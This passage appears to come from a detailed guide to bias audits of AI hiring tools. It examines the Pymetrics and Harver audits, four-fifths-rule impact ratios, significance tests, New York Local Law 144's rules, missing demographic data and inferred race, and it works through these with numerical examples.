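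The auditors then went back to the model that Pymetrics had chosen for this client. They filled the gaps in the bias group with each of the seven methods and recalculated the lowest impact ratio at a range of cutoffs. The results barely changed, and with every method the model passed the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile. Filling the gaps with the median had distorted the data but had not caused a false pass.

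That is good evidence for this model at the cutoffs Pymetrics normally uses. It doesn't cover an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants, because the auditors did not report a pass at the 90th percentile. Their graph also shows only the lowest ratio at each cutoff, without naming the group or giving its selection rate.

Finally, the auditors trained new models on data filled with each method. For each one, they picked the model whose accuracy was closest to the original's. Four of the seven are enough to show the pattern:

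| Method for filling gaps | Features used | AUC | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (Pymetrics's model) | 44 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Extra trees | 45 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbors, equal weights | 53 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The decision tree gave the fairest model, with a clearly higher impact ratio at the 80th percentile, but it missed more of the successful employees. Two of the nearest-neighbor methods gave the least fair models. The auditors thought extra trees might be the best compromise, since it was about as fair as the median and found slightly more of the successful employees. They warned that this might not hold for other datasets.

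In the joint paper, however, Wilson and colleagues write that they could not find an alternative model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and they omit the results to save space. Perhaps they meant that no model was better on both counts. Still, someone who read only the paper would not learn that the auditors had found a fairer model, or how much lower its recall was, so anyone judging this audit should read the original report.

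### What the accuracy figures mean

The four figures for Pymetrics's model describe how well it could tell the employer's successful employees from the comparison players.

An AUC of 0.72 means that if you picked one successful employee and one comparison player at random, the model would give the employee the higher score about 72% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. The other three figures depend on where the cutoff falls and are easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose there were 100 successful employees and 150 comparison players, a mix that roughly reproduces the published results:

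- The model correctly picks out 75 of the 100 employees, a recall of 0.75.
- It also picks 46 of the comparison players. Of the 121 people it picks, 75 are employees, a precision of 0.62.
- It is right about 75 employees and 104 comparison players, or 179 of 250 people, an accuracy of 0.72.

With that mix, a model that rejected everyone would be right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.72 is only 12 percentage points better than rejecting everyone. But some of the 46 people counted as mistakes might do the job well, since nobody knows how the comparison players would perform in it.

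Wilson and colleagues do not say which people these figures come from. If Pymetrics calculated them on the same employees whose data was used to train the model, they are probably too high. An audit report should say whose data the figures are based on, and an employer that receives such figures from a vendor should ask. Either way, the figures measure only how well the model identifies people like the current staff, which is not evidence that it predicts how new hires will perform.

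### What the pass covered

The auditors wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to limits they described at length. They had full data for only one client's model. For the others they had the code but not the data, so they could check the method but not recalculate the results.

The pass also applied only to the standard process. Pymetrics let clients add or remove features, change the groups it tested, or replace the four-fifths rule. The auditors made no claim about models built that way, so an employer with a customized model cannot rely on this audit. The auditors also had no data from four new games testing numerical and logical reasoning, although they noted that models using those games would go through the same bias test.

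The auditors assumed good faith, although Brookings recommends looking for signs of manipulation in the data, code and models. Watching Pymetrics build a model live made it unlikely that the company had shown them fake code, but it did little to rule out that the company had chosen a dataset to make its model look good.

The audit that Pymetrics passed also didn't cover results after launch or the games' relevance to a job. Wilson said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he didn't feel entirely qualified to judge the games because he isn't a cognitive scientist. Pymetrics had shown the auditors a confidential presentation on whether the games worked, and the auditors urged the company to publish the results.

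Ryan Carrier, who runs the standards group ForHumanity, told HR Brew that reports like this one are "a consulting gig" and not audits, because they have no independent standards, no certified auditors and nothing to stop findings from going back to the company. He is right that the standard wasn't independent, since the auditors measured Pymetrics against a test it had chosen. But the auditors kept the right to publish a failure, which consultants don't normally do. Polli had told Fortune that the four-fifths rule should be a "minimum standard for avoiding bias", and the audit is best read as evidence that Pymetrics had built a process to meet that minimum.

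### Is the bias group a fair test?

The pass depends entirely on the bias group, whose makeup the auditors could not check directly. They were concerned that people who volunteer their race and sex may differ from those who don't, and that people who played the games in the past may differ from those who apply for a particular job.

Pymetrics had studied the first problem, using about 40,000 people from four clients that shared their own demographic records. It found that the share of people who disclosed their details did not depend on their demographic group. The finding is reassuring, but it came from the vendor and shows only that groups were equally willing to answer. Within a group, the people who answered might still play the games differently from those who didn't.

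On the second problem, Pymetrics gave the auditors summaries showing that its players came from 191 countries, with about 40% from the United States. Its models covered jobs in 16 of the 23 major categories in the US government's classification of occupations. The auditors found this variety somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the players resembled the applicants for a given job. Pymetrics matched the bias group to a job by language and type of device but only occasionally by region, so data from players in other countries may have affected whether a model met a US legal standard.

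The company said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors thought this a reasonable remedy but did not check whether the company had done it.

Another problem, which the auditors do not discuss, is that Pymetrics used the bias group both to choose the features and to test the finished model. A feature set can get a good ratio because it is fair or because it happens to suit the people in that group. A search that keeps the best ratios will tend to select some feature sets that did well by chance, and testing the finished model on the same people can't reveal this. This is an inference from how the search works, and the auditors did not measure the effect.

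In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) used Boston mortgage data to demonstrate the general problem. On each of ten random splits of the data, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice as large as that of any other type. Yet on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who had tried only that split would have chosen logistic regression as the fairest type.

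The effect at Pymetrics was probably much smaller because its panel was large. If 10,000 people are split evenly among five racial and ethnic groups, with 2,000 in each, and the cutoff is at the 70th percentile, an impact ratio near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. A feature set with a true ratio of 0.77 would then appear to pass a little more than a fifth of the time, and a search that tries many sets is likely to find some of these. This could easily determine whether a model that scores 0.81 passes, but it doesn't matter for one that scores 0.95.

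A different population can change the result far more. Black and colleagues also trained models in one part of Boston and tested them in another, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. A larger panel would not have prevented this increase. When a Pymetrics model does worse on real applicants than on the bias group, the cause could be either luck in the search or a difference between the two populations, and each calls for a different remedy.

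Developers can easily check whether a model passed the fairness test during the search only by luck. Pymetrics had more than 600,000 past players, so it could have used one panel for the search and another for a single test of the finished model. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance, which would stop them from drawing new panels until one gave a pass. An auditor can similarly check models already in use by drawing a new panel and counting how many models still reach 0.8.

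## Calculating selection rates and impact ratios

The bias group lets Pymetrics test a model before anyone applies for the job. Once people have applied, an auditor can count the tool's recommendations, as New York requires every year. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, and it is worth checking because one of the two published Pymetrics audits appears to contain mistakes.

### Counting outcomes by group

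The auditor first has to decide what counts as a favorable outcome, such as a recommendation from the tool, an interview or a job offer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rule doesn't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Harver's 2025 audit counted recommendations. That is the right choice for judging the software, because an interview also depends on a recruiter, but recommendations don't show who got hired. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work at Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits, argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2024) that figures for the model alone will always be incomplete for this reason.

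Calculating a selection rate also requires a threshold for counting an applicant as selected. Harver's software gives each applicant a percentile rank and one of three labels: Do Not Recommend, Recommend or Highly Recommend. The 2025 audit counted everyone above the 50th percentile, the default cutoff for Recommend, as selected.

The auditor then counts how many people in each group applied and how many cleared the threshold. The 2025 audit left anyone who didn't finish the games out of both counts. It also had to leave out the many applicants whose race or sex Harver didn't know.

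### The impact ratio

Those counts give each group's selection rate, and the auditor uses the rates to calculate impact ratios:

- impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

In the 2025 audit, which Pymetrics reproduces in full, Black applicants had the highest rate of any racial group and Asian applicants had the lowest of the four large groups:

- Black applicants: 0.590 of 16,908
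- Asian applicants: 0.539 of 58,958
- Asian applicants' impact ratio: 0.539 / 0.590 = 0.914

This impact ratio comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the models would have recommended about 3,000 more Asian applicants if they had recommended them at the same rate as Black applicants.

### Testing for chance

A two-sample z-test asks how large a gap is compared with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. Call the higher selection rate s₁ and the lower one s₂, and the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂. The version that Bommasani and colleagues use first pools the two groups to get an overall rate, p:

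- p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)
- z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

For Black and Asian applicants in 2025, p is 0.550 and the denominator of the second formula is 0.00434. The gap is 0.051, so z is about 11.8. Analysts usually call a gap significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a z of 11.8.

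The true figure may be somewhat lower than 11.8, because the test assumes that every result is independent, and one person can apply for several jobs and get similar scores each time. The audit's tables label a column "applicants" while a footnote refers to "applications", so it isn't clear whether such a person counts once or several times. Correcting for repeat applications could not plausibly reduce the figure to anything near 1.96.

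With a small sample, the two tests can disagree the other way. Suppose a tool recommends 24 of 40 men and 18 of 40 women:

- selection rates: 0.60 and 0.45
- women's impact ratio: 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75
- z = 0.15 / 0.112 = 1.34

The tool fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Two more recommendations for women would have raised the ratio to 0.83. With the same rates and 400 people in each group, the gap would be statistically significant (z = 4.2).

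Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Neither example meets both conditions. Harver's gap is real but fairly small, with a ratio of at least 0.8. The small sample has a ratio below 0.8, but its z is under 1.96, so the gap might be large or might not exist. An audit that reports only "no adverse impact" would hide this difference.

A range for the ratio is more informative. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for Harver's 0.914 runs from about 0.90 to 0.93. For the small sample, it runs from 0.49 to 1.15, which includes severe disadvantage and a slight advantage for women. BABL AI's criteria required Harver to calculate significance and uncertainty, but the published tables include neither. Readers can work out both from the counts and rates. For groups of fewer than 30, the 2023 criteria called for Fisher's exact test,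 which calculates the probability directly from the counts, without an approximation.

### The 2023 and 2025 results

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers people who applied in 2022, and the 2025 audit covers those who applied in 2024. These are the published figures for every group large enough to get an impact ratio:

| Group | Rate, 2023 audit | Ratio, 2023 audit | Rate, 2025 audit | Ratio, 2025 audit |
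|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.561 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Women | 0.547 | 0.975 | 0.540 | 0.992 |
| White | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.967 |
| Black | 0.507 | 0.915 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| Hispanic | 0.538 | 0.971 | 0.542 | 0.918 |
| Asian | 0.508 | 0.917 | 0.539 | 0.914 |
| White men | 0.574 | 0.960 | 0.566 | 0.974 |
| White women | 0.598 | 1.000 | 0.572 | 0.984 |
| Black men | 0.530 | 0.887 | 0.581 | 1.000 |
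| Black women | 0.563 | 0.942 | 0.579 | 0.996 |
| Hispanic men | 0.546 | 0.914 | 0.533 | 0.917 |
| Hispanic women | 0.570 | 0.953 | 0.553 | 0.952 |
| Asian men | 0.524 | 0.877 | 0.536 | 0.921 |
| Asian women | 0.521 | 0.871 | 0.535 | 0.921 |

No published ratio is below 0.8 in either year. The biggest change is for Black applicants, who went from the lowest selection rate of the four racial groups to the highest. The ratio for Asian applicants barely changed, but the two audits measured it against different groups. Each audit pools many jobs, so a different mix of employers and applicants could have produced these shifts even if Pymetrics didn't change its models.

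The 2023 figures are also inconsistent. The table by sex lists 197,821 men, but the table combining sex and race lists 237,416, even though it counts only men who also gave their race. Swapping the "male" and "female" labels in the first table would fix this. It would also match the second table, where women had higher rates than men in every racial group except Asian applicants. So women, not men, probably had the higher overall rate that year.

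The second problem affects the results by race. The table gives a rate of 0.554 for White applicants overall, which is lower than the rate for either White men (0.574) or White women (0.598). That could happen only if White applicants who didn't give their sex had a much lower rate. Multiplying the rates by the counts shows that the models recommended about 89,200 White men and women in total. Dividing that by all 161,030 White applicants gives 0.554, which leaves no recommendations for the 8,286 who gave their race but not their sex.

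The same holds, to within rounding, for all seven racial groups. It is much more likely that someone counted 19,839 people as applicants but left out their recommendations than that the models recommended almost none of them. Among people who gave both race and sex, the selection rates are 0.584 for White applicants, 0.557 for Hispanic, 0.548 for Black and 0.523 for Asian. With these rates, the impact ratio falls from 0.917 to 0.895 for Asian applicants and rises from 0.915 to 0.938 for Black applicants.

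Neither mistake would have changed the verdict, but BABL AI passed tables with errors that a reader can find by adding up the rows. The 2025 tables do better on the same checks. The rate for Black applicants overall, 0.590, is higher than the rate for either Black men or Black women, but these figures can be consistent if the models recommended about 64% of the 2,676 Black applicants whose sex was unknown.

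### Moving the threshold

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take an assessment. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the men's average is higher by a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a modest difference, and the two curves mostly overlap. The impact ratio depends on how selective the employer is:

| Employer interviews | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
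|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Top 30% | 343 | 257 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

The scores are the same in every row. A tool can pass at the median and fail badly at the cutoff an employer uses, because a small difference in group averages produces a larger relative difference among the highest scores.

Harver's clients can change the percentile bands, but the 2025 audit tested only the 50th percentile, so an employer that interviews only Highly Recommend applicants can't learn its impact ratio from the audit. When Northeastern examined Pymetrics's process in 2020, a new model had to pass at both the 50th and 70th percentiles on the bias group. It is odd that the yearly audit checks fewer thresholds than the vendor checked before launch. Harver already has every applicant's percentile, so it could publish ratios for the 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles with almost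 no extra work. An employer with its own cutoff should ask for the ratio at that cutoff.

### New York's scoring rate

Some tools give a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. For these, New York lets auditors use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the sample's median score. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate, just as with selection rates.

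In the example above, the scoring rates are 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women, so the ratio is 0.82, as shown in the first row of the table. This ratio stays the same however many candidates the employer interviews. An employer that interviews the top tenth of candidates could publish an audit showing 0.82 while selecting women at 0.64 times the rate of men.

The scoring rate can hide a gap completely. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticize it for missing differences away from the median. Suppose men and women both average 50, but the men's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the women's a standard deviation of 10. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews people who score above 60, it selects about 25% of the men and 16% of the women, a ratio of 0.63. With a cutoff of 40, women would have the higher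 selection rate.

An earlier draft of New York's rule compared average scores, which would also have missed this gap. Filippi and colleagues, who work at the London company Holistic AI, proposed two other measures that compare the whole range of scores. They found that both of the city's measures could miss bias in both real recruitment data and invented examples. Their measures would be useful for flagging possible bias, but an employer that knows its cutoff is still better off calculating the ratio at that cutoff.

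Scores with only a few possible values cause another difficulty, because many candidates may tie at the median and New York's definition counts only those above it. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* page describes a tool with 11 possible ratings, from zero to five stars in half-star steps, and its March 2026 audit uses scoring rates. If the median is three stars, the audit is in effect testing a cutoff of three and a half. That may be sensible, but the employer should know which cutoff the ratio describes.

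Harver reports selection rates, but its threshold is near the middle of the distribution, and the models recommended about 54% of applicants in 2024. Its published impact ratios therefore have much the same weakness as ratios based on scoring rates.

### Groups below 2%

New York lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and rate, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The exception exists because every group's rate is compared with the highest rate. If three people in a group of four get a recommendation, that group's rate of 0.75 could make every large group look disadvantaged.

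But 2% of a large dataset can be a lot of people. The 2023 audit excluded 8,693 applicants of two or more races, who made up 1.96% of those who gave their race. Their rate of 0.533 was 0.96 of the White rate, which raises no concern, but the sample was clearly large enough to analyze.

The exclusion made more difference to the 2023 combinations. The highest rate belonged to 729 Native American women, at 0.667. Because they were under 2%, White women became the standard instead, at 0.598. Against the Native American women's rate, three large groups would have fallen below 0.8:

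- Asian women: 0.781
- Asian men: 0.786
- Black men: 0.795

All three gaps are statistically significant, with z above 7. By the test that Bommasani and colleagues apply, the 2023 audit would therefore have shown adverse impact against groups containing about 186,000 applicants. The ratios are less certain, since the 95% interval for Asian women runs from 0.74 to 0.82. Without the exclusion, the table would have contained failures, but that does not show that the exclusion concealed discrimination.

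In 2025, Native American women again had the highest rate, at 0.645, but there were only 138 of them. Measured against that rate, only men of two or more races, who were also excluded, would have had a ratio below 0.8. Their rate was 0.506, which gives a ratio of 0.784.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the 2% rule. They point out that Native American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander residents are each under 2% of New York's population, as are men and women of two or more races when counted separately. An audit whose applicants resembled the city's population could therefore leave these groups out of the ratios every year.

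A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants who had reported their race before analyzing a position. An auditor could also calculate every group's ratio but choose the comparison group only from groups above a larger minimum, such as 500 people. This would keep small groups in the audit without using them as the comparison group. Under this method, the Native American women would have been the comparison group in 2023 but not in 2025.

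### Combinations of race and sex

The combined ratios that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires can reveal gaps that don't appear in ratios by race or sex alone. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool recommends 60 White men, 45 White women, 45 Black men and 60 Black women. The tool has recommended 105 of the 200 applicants of each sex and 105 of the 200 of each race, so every ratio by race or sex alone is 1.00. But White women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.75 with a z of 2.1, so the tool has an adverse impact on both.

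The differences in Harver's data are smaller. In the 2023 audit, the lowest ratio among the combinations was 0.871, compared with 0.895 by race alone once the denominators are corrected. In the 2025 audit, the corresponding figures were 0.917 and 0.914.

Combining seven racial groups with two sexes produces 14 groups, each with fewer people than the group it came from. The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that one of them has the highest rate by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios. This is a good reason to publish ranges alongside the ratios, but not to skip the calculation.

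### How much weight to give the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule has several advantages. It is easy to calculate, and lawyers and regulators already know what it means. It comes from the federal agencies' own Guidelines, although the Office of Legal Counsel now rejects the reading of the law behind them. It requires no information about how well anyone would have done the job, so an auditor can use it as soon as applications arrive. Unlike a significance test, it also measures the size of a gap. In Harver's 2025 audit, the difference between men and women was half a percentage point, with a ratio of 0.992. Almost no one would want to redesign a tool over a gap that small, but it was statistically significant, with z above 2, because the audit covered more than 280,000 people.

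Whether an impact ratio is above or below 0.8 is not enough to decide if a tool is fair. A ratio of 0.79 is barely different from 0.81, and the choices described above can easily move a tool from one to the other. The result also depends on whether the ratio compares acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, its impact ratio is 0.92, which passes, but it rejects women five times as often as men. A tool that accepts 5% of men and 3.9% of women fails with a ratio of 0.78, though the gap is only about one percentage point.

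Even an impact ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that a tool is fair. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample, without measuring anything about them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino similarly argue that proportional outcomes don't show that a model judges qualifications accurately.

The Guidelines are worded more cautiously than many audits. They state that agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so an auditor should treat a ratio of 0.78 as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. An auditor should also investigate a ratio of 0.85 if the sample is large and the employer's cutoff is higher than the one in the audit.

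## Choosing the data for a bias audit

An auditor needs to know each applicant's race and sex, and what the tool recommended for them. Vendors have every applicant's recommendation but often lack race and sex data for most applicants. Which records the auditor uses and how they handle missing data can change a ratio more than any choice of formula.

### One employer's records, pooled records or test data

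New York City expects auditors to use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets several employers pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The guidance sets no minimum contribution, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

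If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which the city defines as anything that isn't historical data. The city doesn't say what counts as significant, so the auditor decides.

An employer's own records are the best evidence about that employer, because they reflect its applicants, jobs and cutoff. But an employer with 300 applicants a year may have fewer than ten in some groups, and one more recommendation in a group that small can move its ratio from a fail to a pass. An employer that has just bought the tool has no records yet.

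Pooling data from several employers provides enough people to compare small groups, but the result may not describe any single employer. At Pymetrics, for example, the pooled ratios passed, but about one in ten positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

Test data lets an auditor examine a tool before employers use it to screen applicants. According to the auditing firm Holistic AI, companies typically collect this data by recruiting people from online panels to take the assessment and state their demographics. These people have no job at stake, so they may try less hard than real applicants, and they may differ from them in other ways. The city requires an explanation of where test data came from but sets no standard for its quality.

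An employer with enough applicants should ask for its own results alongside the pooled ones. A new client could start with pooled data from similar jobs and repeat the calculation on its own applicants after a few months.

### What 116 published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the data auditors use. The researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to collect every audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so they searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They saved permanent copies because some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one.

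After hundreds of hours, the team had 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. They put the results into a dataset, checked every entry by hand against the original report, and published it with their code.

They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

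That 53% sounds worse than it is. An audit under the New York rules can contain 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so one low ratio may be due to chance. An earlier study cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that 96% of the individual ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The 116 audits are also not all independent. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". Pooled data could explain the overlap, but they could not establish the cause in every case.

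About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. It was unclear which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data was useless for detecting bias. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would give every group about the same selection rate whatever the tool did. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same rate.

The historical data was more realistic but hard to interpret. The authors could not identify the job in 62% of audits, and often could not tell how much of a pooled dataset came from the employer that posted the report. They also criticized scoring rates based on the median, because employers set their cutoffs elsewhere. They had to leave two HackerRank tools that look for cheating out of the analysis of ratios, because being "selected" by those tools was the bad outcome.

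### Why race and sex are missing

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that companies may never have asked, applicants may have declined to answer, or records may be inconsistent.

Applicants have reason to be cautious about giving demographic information to the organization deciding whether to hire them. Employers may not want to hold that information either. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) describes collecting it as complex and sensitive. Pymetrics's data included race for only 40.2% of applicants in the outcome study, and some of the gaps in its data may come from employers that didn't let the vendor ask.

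New York's guidance gives employers little reason to collect demographic data on their applicants. An employer that collects none can use other employers' records or test data instead, so it may never learn how the tool treats its own applicants.

### How a passing ratio can fail

Suppose 2,400 people take an assessment:

- 1,000 say they are White, and the tool recommends 600 of them (0.60).
- 500 say they are Black, and the tool recommends 250 of them (0.50).
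- 900 don't give their race, and the tool recommends 450 of them (0.50).

Black applicants' impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83, which passes. The auditor can publish that figure with a note that it excludes 900 people.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the missing people could move such a ratio. For a group with *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* people of unknown race:

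- lowest possible selection rate = s / (a + x)
- highest possible selection rate = (s + x) / (a + x)

They divide each result by the highest group's published rate. In the example, Black applicants' rate could range from 250/1,400 to 1,150/1,400, so their ratio could range from 0.30 to 1.37.

The low end assumes that all 900 were Black and that the tool rejected every one of them. The authors acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to belong to one group. They therefore also tried dividing the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, which would make 300 of the 900 Black. The table compares these assumptions with two that also respect the 450 recommendations the tool actually made:

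| Assumption about the 900 | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.833 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 0.179 | 0.600 | 0.298 |
| 300 are Black, and the tool rejected all 300 | 0.313 | 0.600 | 0.521 |
| 300 are Black, and the tool recommended 50% of each group | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.889 |
| 300 are Black, and the tool recommended 40% of them and 55% of the White applicants | 0.463 | 0.581 | 0.796 |

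The assumptions in the last row are not extreme. The missing people have the same racial mix as everyone else, and the gap between the groups is 15 percentage points instead of 10, which is enough to turn a pass into a fail. The assumptions in the row above are about as believable, but they improve the ratio.

Across the published audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to one group. If the missing people were divided in proportion, the figure was 28%. These percentages measure how often the published data can't rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools violate it.

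### Which assumptions are plausible

Missing answers about race distort a ratio when applicants who skip the question score differently from applicants of the same race who answer it, so an auditor should look for that difference. Unequal response rates alone don't distort the ratio. Suppose half of Black applicants and a tenth of White applicants skip the question. If they do as well on the assessment as applicants of the same race who answer, every group's selection rate is still right.

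The selection rate of the people who gave no race is a good place to start, because the vendor always has it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing it, which New York doesn't require. In the example, that rate is 0.50, compared with 0.57 for everyone who answered. If race were the only reason for the difference, all 900 people who skipped the question would have to be Black. More likely, they differ in some other way, perhaps because they also rushed through the assessment. An auditor who sees this difference should not assume that the people who gave no race resemble the rest.

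The reason data is missing also matters. If one employer never asked for it, the main concern is that that employer's jobs or applicants are unusual. If applicants saw the question and declined to answer, they may differ from those who answered. An auditor should count these cases separately.

Pymetrics used its clients' records to check who answers its survey. An auditor could sometimes use an employer's records to determine whether people who answered scored differently from people in the same racial group who didn't.

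If there is no such evidence, the auditor can still report the point where the result changes. In the example, assuming 300 of the missing people are Black, the ratio drops below 0.8 if the tool recommended 121 or fewer of them, or about 40%. A reader can judge whether that is believable more easily than whether a range from 0.30 to 1.37 is worrying. For very small groups, a few missing people can make almost any ratio possible, and the auditor should say so.

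Audit results also change for reasons unrelated to missing data. Using US census survey data, Tomar hid some people's race and sex labels from methods meant to make a model fairer, and recorded which method an auditor would then recommend. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample. Tomar always used the true labels to measure the results, so this doesn't show that missing labels are harmless when calculating an impact ratio. It does suggest reporting how much results vary between reruns alongside any effect that an auditor attributes to missing data.

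### Inferring race from names and addresses

Another option is to guess each person's race. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood. *STRATA* (2025), a paper proposing an alternative, reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. The errors are systematic, since BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White. The paper also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

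Wrong race labels tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of 1,000 White applicants and 47% of 500 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.78. The inference method labels 100 of the Black applicants as White and 50 of the White applicants as Black, so 90% of its labels are right. If the tool recommends mislabeled people at the same rate as the rest of their own group, the auditor will calculate a ratio of 0.82. The result can also depend on arbitrary settings, such as the minimum probability required to assign a race, according to research reviewed in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

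New York's guidance says that auditors cannot use inferred data. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes, the analysis then excludes people who don't report their race, even if the tool itself infers their race. But Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) report in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that city regulators told them inference might be acceptable for test data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* uses inferred race and sex, and warns that the city would probably classify the dataset as test data.

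The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* notes that data protection law still applies to inferred data, although estimates for whole groups could avoid processing identifiable information about individuals. An auditor who uses inferred data should keep those results separate from results based on self-reported data and test the inference method on applicants whose race is known.

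### Five audits compared

These published audits show how much the data can vary under the same law. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer posted, covers assessments for interns and new graduates. BABL AI audited Eightfold's matching model and AI Interviewer, and Harver's hiring platform other than Pymetrics. PwC (2026) published results for a tool it was about to introduce.

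| Tool and audit date | Source of data | Sample | Lowest ratio | Race unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, July 2023 | Several employers, 2021–22 | About 2,100 to 29,000 per assessment | 0.75 | Under 3% |
| Eightfold matching model, March 2025 | Eightfold's customers, 2023–24 | About 76 million applications | 0.907 | 79% |
| Harver platform, November 2025 | Not stated, April–May 2025 | 285 applicants | 0.75 | 5% |
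| PwC, May 2026 | PwC's own applications, June 2025–April 2026 | 95,715 records, 83,358 of them analyzed by race | 0.81 | Not stated |
| Eightfold AI Interviewer, June 2026 | Invented candidates for race, real ones from 2025 for sex and age | 1,666 invented, 2,880 real | 0.902 for age, 0.939 for race and sex | None for race, 43% for sex |

Chance is a much more plausible explanation for Harver's ratio of 0.75 than for HireVue's. Harver's platform recommended six of eight men of two or more races and all eight Asian men. If the two rejections had fallen at random among these 16 men, both would have landed in the first group about 23% of the time. HireVue's lowest ratio came from a test of safety and compliance, where the average selection rate was 0.57 for 106 Black men and 0.77 for 569 White women.

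Harver's platform also recommended about 88% of the applicants whose sex was known, although the audit describes the cutoff as the 46th percentile of "the population". That population must be a different group, because the cutoff would otherwise have passed only about 54% of these applicants. A tool that recommends nearly everyone will usually have ratios close to 1, so an employer with a stricter cutoff would learn little from this audit.

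DCI Consulting Group took the most care over pooling data. It calculated results separately for each employer's use of HireVue and averaged them, because jobs and applicants differ. But it excluded a group from an employer's results if fewer than three of its members passed or fewer than three failed. For example, if only two of an employer's 40 Black applicants passed, that result would not count. The low share of unknowns is based only on the uses that DCI analyzed, so it may not describe everyone who took the assessments.

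DCI also chose one comparison group for all employers, balancing a high selection rate against having enough data. On the agreeableness test, it compared everyone with Black women, which gave ratios of 0.94 for Black men and 1.22 for Asian women. Compared with Asian women, Black men would have had a ratio of roughly 0.77, if the same employers contributed to both figures.

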